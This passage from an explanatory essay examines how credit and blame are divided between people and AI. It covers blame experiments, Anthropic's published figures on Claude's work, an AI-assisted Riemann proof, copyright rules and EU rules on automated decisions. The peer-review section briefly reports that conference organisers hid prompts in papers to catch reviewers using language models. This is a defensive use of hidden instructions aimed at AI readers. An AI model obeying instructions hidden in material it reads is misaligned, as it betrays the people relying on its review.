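A funder could ask a colleague or a reviewer instead of the applicant, but observers have their own assumptions. In *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, He, Houde and Weisz (2025) surveyed 155 knowledge workers, who gave an AI less credit than a human partner for equivalent contributions. The credit also depended on the kind and amount of contribution and on who had taken the initiative.

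People seem to treat blame similarly. In the experiment described earlier, participants who imagined making discriminatory loan decisions took more responsibility when their teammate was an AI than when it was a person. Nyilasy and colleagues ran three more experiments, with 602, 296 and 601 participants, who rated responsibility on a slider from 0 (entirely the teammate's) to 100 (entirely that of the person being judged).

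| Who is judged | What the team did | AI teammate | Human teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee | Falsified clients' financial information | about 65 | 51 |
| An employee | Put the wrong file numbers on applications | 65 | 54 |
| The participant | Lent more than clients could repay | 59 | 48 |
| An employee | Discriminated against applicants | 64 | 55 |
| The participant | Discriminated against applicants | 56 | 45 |

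The gap was about as large for a filing error as for falsified records. In the experiment that compared the two, participants also thought the human had much more freedom to decide than the AI, and this belief statistically accounted for about 44% of the gap. In the other two experiments, neither participants' impression of whether the teammate had a mind nor a feeling that their own worth was under threat explained the gap.

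The last column is a useful check on the slider, because two people doing the same job should get 50 each if nothing distinguishes them. Observers gave 51 to 55 to the employee they were asked about, while participants gave themselves only 45 to 48. If two colleagues each accepted 45% of the blame for discrimination, 10% of it would be unassigned. People therefore don't inflate their part in everything, although the spouses did over-claim their part in arguments.

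The scenarios didn't describe who had done what, so the answers show what people assume without evidence. Those answers differed by 10 points depending only on whether the teammate was an AI. An applicant who thinks of AI as a tool might make the same assumption and honestly report 90%, even if they remembered every prompt perfectly.

### Why the factory inspectors did better

The students in Douer and Meyer's factory experiment gave much better answers, and on average could tell in which conditions they had contributed more.

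Their task was easier to judge. They could always tell the classifier's judgement from their own, they chose between the same two options many times, and points showed them how well they were doing. They also didn't have to remember anything for a week. The handgrip teams had a similar advantage, since each squeeze was a separate event that anyone could count, and they over-claimed less than the co-authors.

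The students also didn't have to name a percentage, and averaging over many of them removes a lot of individual error. A funder who asks one applicant for one percentage has neither advantage. No experiment has varied the feedback, the range of choices and the visibility of the advice separately, so we can't tell which mattered most.

The loan officer is somewhere between the inspector and the applicant. The AI's recommendation is visible on every file and the decision is simple, but a loan may take years to default, and the officer never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Officers might therefore know roughly how often they overrule the AI without knowing whether doing so helps. A bank could ask its officers how many recommendations they changed last month and compare their answers with its records. If they were far off on this easier question, the bank would have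 little reason to trust what they say about the rest of their influence.

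## What do published figures and legal tests of the human share measure?

Companies publish figures for how much of their work AI does, but subtracting such a figure from 100% can give a misleading human share. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). Its securities filing said that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its codebase that month, according to *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), from the Chinese news site 金融界. Subtraction would leave people with 74% of the work by the first figure and less than 10% by the second.

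These and other published figures about Anthropic count different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Out of what | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% led by Claude | Work that Claude can mostly complete from a high-level prompt | AI research and development at Anthropic, August 2026 | None |
| Over 90% of code | Contributions that Claude wrote | All contributions to the codebase, September 2026 | None |
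| 45 times as much code | Code contributed per engineer per day, third quarter of 2026 | Not a share | The daily average for 2024 |
| 70% of planning, 20% of execution | Decisions credited to the user | Decisions of each kind in programming sessions | None |
| 80% of the acceleration | Extra speed due to AI assistance | All the extra speed | The company's earlier pace |

### How both figures can be true

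Huamani (2026) gives Anthropic's definitions in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*. Claude leads a task if it can complete most of the work "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" under human supervision. It collaborates if it does large chunks of the work under close human direction. Anthropic said Claude collaborated on about 90% of its research and development. This figure presumably includes the 26%, since the two add up to more than 100%.

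When Claude writes code under close direction, its share of the code therefore rises, but the share of work it leads does not. Suppose a company has 100 equal tasks, and every task that involves code produces the same amount of code.

| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Code written by Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Claude leads, with code | 20 | 100% |
| Claude leads, without code | 6 | – |
| A person leads, with code | 40 | 85% |
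| A person leads, without code | 34 | – |

Claude leads 26 of the 100 tasks. It also writes all the code for 20 tasks and 85% of the code for another 40, which comes to 90% of the total.

Neither figure shows who determined the results. A researcher might think of an experiment that nobody else would have tried and describe it to Claude in two sentences. If Claude then wrote the code, ran the experiment and reported the outcome, Claude would count as having led the task and written all the code. If Claude instead proposed the experiment and a researcher supervised every step, the task would count as collaboration, although the idea was Claude's.

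Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes the worry behind the measure as AI making more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. An AI could complete most of every task without making any of those decisions, or choose a whole laboratory's direction while people carried out most of the tasks.

The 26% is also an estimate based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. CoTrace's results varied considerably depending on which model did the labelling, so another company's 26% might not mean the same thing. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and have them monitor figures like this one. The evaluators could check whether the ratings are accurate, but even accurate ratings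 would only describe who completed the task.

Figures like these are easy to misread even without a calculation. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) corrects a widely shared post that misreported an earlier figure. Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May, but the post presented the 80% as a share of the company's engineers.

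### A published share of decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer to measuring the share of decisions people made. It covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. An automatic classifier attributed to people about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) and about 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it).

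Combining the two figures into one percentage would require knowing how many decisions of each kind there were. If a session has 10 planning decisions and 10 execution decisions, the person makes 7 of the first and 2 of the second, or 45% overall. If it has 90 execution decisions instead, the person makes 18 of those, or 25% overall. The person decides just as much about what to build in both sessions, but their share is 20 points lower in the second because the program needed more detailed work.

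The study also found that Claude does more work per instruction when the user knows more about the subject. A measure based on who does how much of the work would therefore tend to give experts a smaller share than beginners, even if the experts' instructions are better.

### A share of the acceleration

The 80% figure is a causal estimate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of this acceleration to AI assistance.

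That is 80% of the increase in speed, not of total progress. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, AI assistance accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1, which is 40% of the new pace. Estimates of the new pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. If the 80% held throughout that range, AI assistance would account for 7% to 52% of the new pace. These figures exclude anything AI had already contributed to the old pace.

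The other 60% isn't the human share either. Without its researchers, Anthropic might have lost far more than 60% of its progress, because much of what AI adds depends on people using it. Outsiders also can't easily check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

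The acceleration shows that the amount of code is a poor measure of its effect. Engineers contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, while the models improved about twice as fast as before. The two comparisons use different starting points, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, makes the same point about an earlier figure of 8 times as much code. Kwa calculates that coding agents have at least doubled researchers' effective output if the new code is as good as the old. Others at METR disagree with the calculation.

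### Credit for the Riemann hypothesis

A single result with two well-known contributors is no easier to divide between them. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. The mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof, found with Claude, on 20 November 2026, as Rubinstein (2026) recounts in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Rubinstein's checks found no errors.

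By Alpöge's account, the work began with a simpler problem in which two very different ideas could be combined. Alpöge steered the work towards combining them for the real problem and found a setting that resembled the simpler one. Claude then made dozens of striking contributions. For example, the argument links a long chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude suggested how long the chain should be. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's summary that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

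The methods described earlier would divide credit for this work very differently. Claude probably wrote nearly all of the 17 million lines, so a line count would give Alpöge almost no credit. But a version posted five days later needs only about 76,000 lines. If a proof can shrink by a factor of more than 200 without changing what it proves, the number of lines someone wrote is a poor measure of their contribution.

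A count of goals would favour Alpöge, who chose the problem and the approach. The but-for test might give both full credit, if Claude would not have found this proof without the guidance and Alpöge would not have completed it without Claude. Nobody has tested either claim. Researchers could test the first by giving the same model the problem without Alpöge's guidance, or with another mathematician's, provided it had no access to the published proof. They can't test what Alpöge would have achieved with several more decades and no AI.

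Alpöge's account is therefore the best evidence about who did what, though it has the usual weaknesses of self-reports. People generally overstate their own part in joint work, so an account that gives a collaborator this much credit is more believable. But Alpöge works for Anthropic, which benefits when people credit Claude. The computer checks establish that each step follows from the others, but not who thought of it.

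*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes a standard way to report these roles. It sorts results into mainly human work, collaboration and essentially autonomous AI work, and rates the importance of the result separately. It also proposes a card that sets out the key exchanges between the mathematicians and the AI. The Riemann proof would presumably count as a collaboration. That category is much less precise than a percentage, but two readers of Alpöge's account would probably agree on it, and the card would show them which ideas came from whom.

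### What a copyright claim has to show

Copyright law doesn't use a percentage either. In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (January 2025), the US Copyright Office concluded that a work needs a human author, and that someone who uses AI as a tool can still be one. The Office decides case by case whether a person determined enough of the expressive elements, meaning the particular words, images or sounds.

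A person can hold copyright in their own writing that remains perceptible in the AI's output, in creative changes they make to the output, and in a creative selection and arrangement of AI-generated pieces. If a grant applicant thoroughly rewrites 2 paragraphs of a 20-paragraph AI draft, the applicant may hold copyright in the rewriting, a tenth of the text, but other people could copy the remaining 18 paragraphs. The test applies to each part of the work, so a small contribution leads to narrow protection instead of none.

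The Office considers prompts alone insufficient for copyright because today's systems determine too much of the expression. Its example is a picture made from a long prompt about a cat in a robe, reading a newspaper and smoking a pipe. The prompt didn't mention the cat's breed or pose, so the system determined them. An applicant's detailed prompt could therefore account for 60% of the information in a proposal, by the measure described earlier, without giving the applicant copyright in any of the wording the AI produced. Picking the best of eight drafts doesn't make someone the author of that draft either.

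Where the US Copyright Office draws the line is debatable. The artist Jason Allen used at least 624 prompts to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, and sued after the Office refused to register the picture without a disclaimer for the AI-generated parts. Allen clearly influenced the result, and painters and photographers also leave things to chance. The Office replies that Jackson Pollock, who dripped paint onto canvas, still controlled the colours, the layers and where the paint went, whereas repeatedly revising a prompt is more like rolling dice again. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court took a more generous view, recognising copyright in an AI-generated picture because the user had chosen and adjusted the prompts and settings.

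In the best-known American case, Stephen Thaler named an AI system as the sole author of a picture. A federal appeals court ruled in March 2025 that the author must be human, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. Because Thaler had claimed no human authorship, the courts didn't have to decide how much would have been enough for copyright.

The Office mostly relies on what applicants tell it. They must describe their contribution and exclude any AI-generated material that is more than trivial. The Office also accepts records of the process. The software company Invoke registered a picture called *A Single Piece of American Cheese* in January 2025 with the help of a time-lapse video showing a person selecting and arranging dozens of AI-generated pieces.

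Copyright protects expression and not ideas, so passing this test wouldn't satisfy a funder like NIH. An applicant can own the text if they put an AI's idea into their own words, but may own none of it if they have the idea and let the AI write it up.

### When a decision counts as automated

The important legal question for a loan officer is whether their involvement is enough to make the decision a human one. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A bank can make solely automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the customer's explicit consent. If it relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the customer ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

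Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, banks cannot avoid these duties by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. Oversight must be meaningful and come from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies automated results without any actual influence on the outcome, the decision still counts as solely automated.

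The EU's Court of Justice extended the rule in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving their score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, the applicant couldn't have learned how the score was calculated, because the bank didn't know and SCHUFA wouldn't have had to explain.

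The Court set no percentage for "strongly", but it relied on the German court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. A rate can therefore be evidence that a decision meets the threshold, even though agreement rates are ambiguous.

Courts also look at who reviewed a decision. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the case of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases. The court found the staff's involvement was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications they had.

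These tests can conflict with the entropy measure in both directions. An officer who overrides one recommendation in ten at random has a share of 47%, but hasn't considered the relevant data. An officer who studies 50 files and agrees with the AI on all of them has a share of 0%, but has the authority and competence to disagree and has used both. If that officer still hasn't changed a recommendation after 5,000 files, it is harder to argue that the officer meets the guidelines' requirement of "actual influence".

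The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 explicitly defines a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement". To judge this, an organisation has to consider how far it reached the decision through profiling, but the answer is still yes or no.

### Does a record settle who is accountable?

Meeting a legal threshold doesn't guarantee that anyone can explain the decision. Ye calls a judgement "unowned" if it affects important work but nobody is prepared to stand behind it, and argues that a better record of contributions wouldn't solve this problem.

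Ye's main example is peer review. The 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) barred some reviewers from using language models and allowed others limited help. The organisers then used hidden prompts to find reviews that broke the stricter rule, and rejected hundreds of papers submitted by people linked to those reviews. The prompts detected AI use, but not whether the reviewers understood their criticisms. A reviewer could have asked a model to tidy up an objection they had thought through, or pasted in a model's objection they couldn't explain.

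A reviewer with a clean record may be unable to defend the review, while a journalist who has done nothing wrong may be punished because a record shows AI help. Ye cites interviews in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists often hid their use of AI because colleagues might think them lazy. These journalists may fully understand and answer for their articles, yet they would lose credit if a log showed AI help.

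Ye would instead have people defend the judgements that matter most and correct any mistakes. A bank could do this when it refuses an applicant, by asking the officer to explain why that applicant was too risky.

The argument is right that a percentage alone can't settle whether a person contributed enough. If an officer contributed 8% to a decision, someone still has to decide whether the officer's duties required more. But explanations can also mislead, because an officer might sincerely defend a view that came from the AI. Ye accepts that records can be evidence, and they are most useful for checking what people claim about their own work.

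Suppose a bank claims that its officers review every recommendation carefully, but one officer has changed none of the last 4,000. Whether this undermines the claim depends on how often a careful officer would have found something to change. If one file in 500 contains an AI mistake that an officer could notice, the 4,000 files should contain about 8. An officer who catches half of such mistakes would make about 4 changes and would have less than a 2% chance of making none, so the record is strong evidence against the bank's claim. If only one file in 20,000 contains such a mistake, the same officer would have a 90% chance of making no changes, and the record is almost no evidence against the claim.

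The same evidence can protect the officer. Ye cites research on "moral crumple zones", where the nearest person takes the blame for a system they had little control over. An officer accused of missing a bad loan could use the bank's own figures to show that the file contained no warning signs.

In both cases the court needs to know how many mistakes the officer could have caught, which isn't in the record of the officer's actions. The bank could find out by adding invented applications with deliberately wrong recommendations to the officer's files and counting how many of those recommendations the officer corrects.
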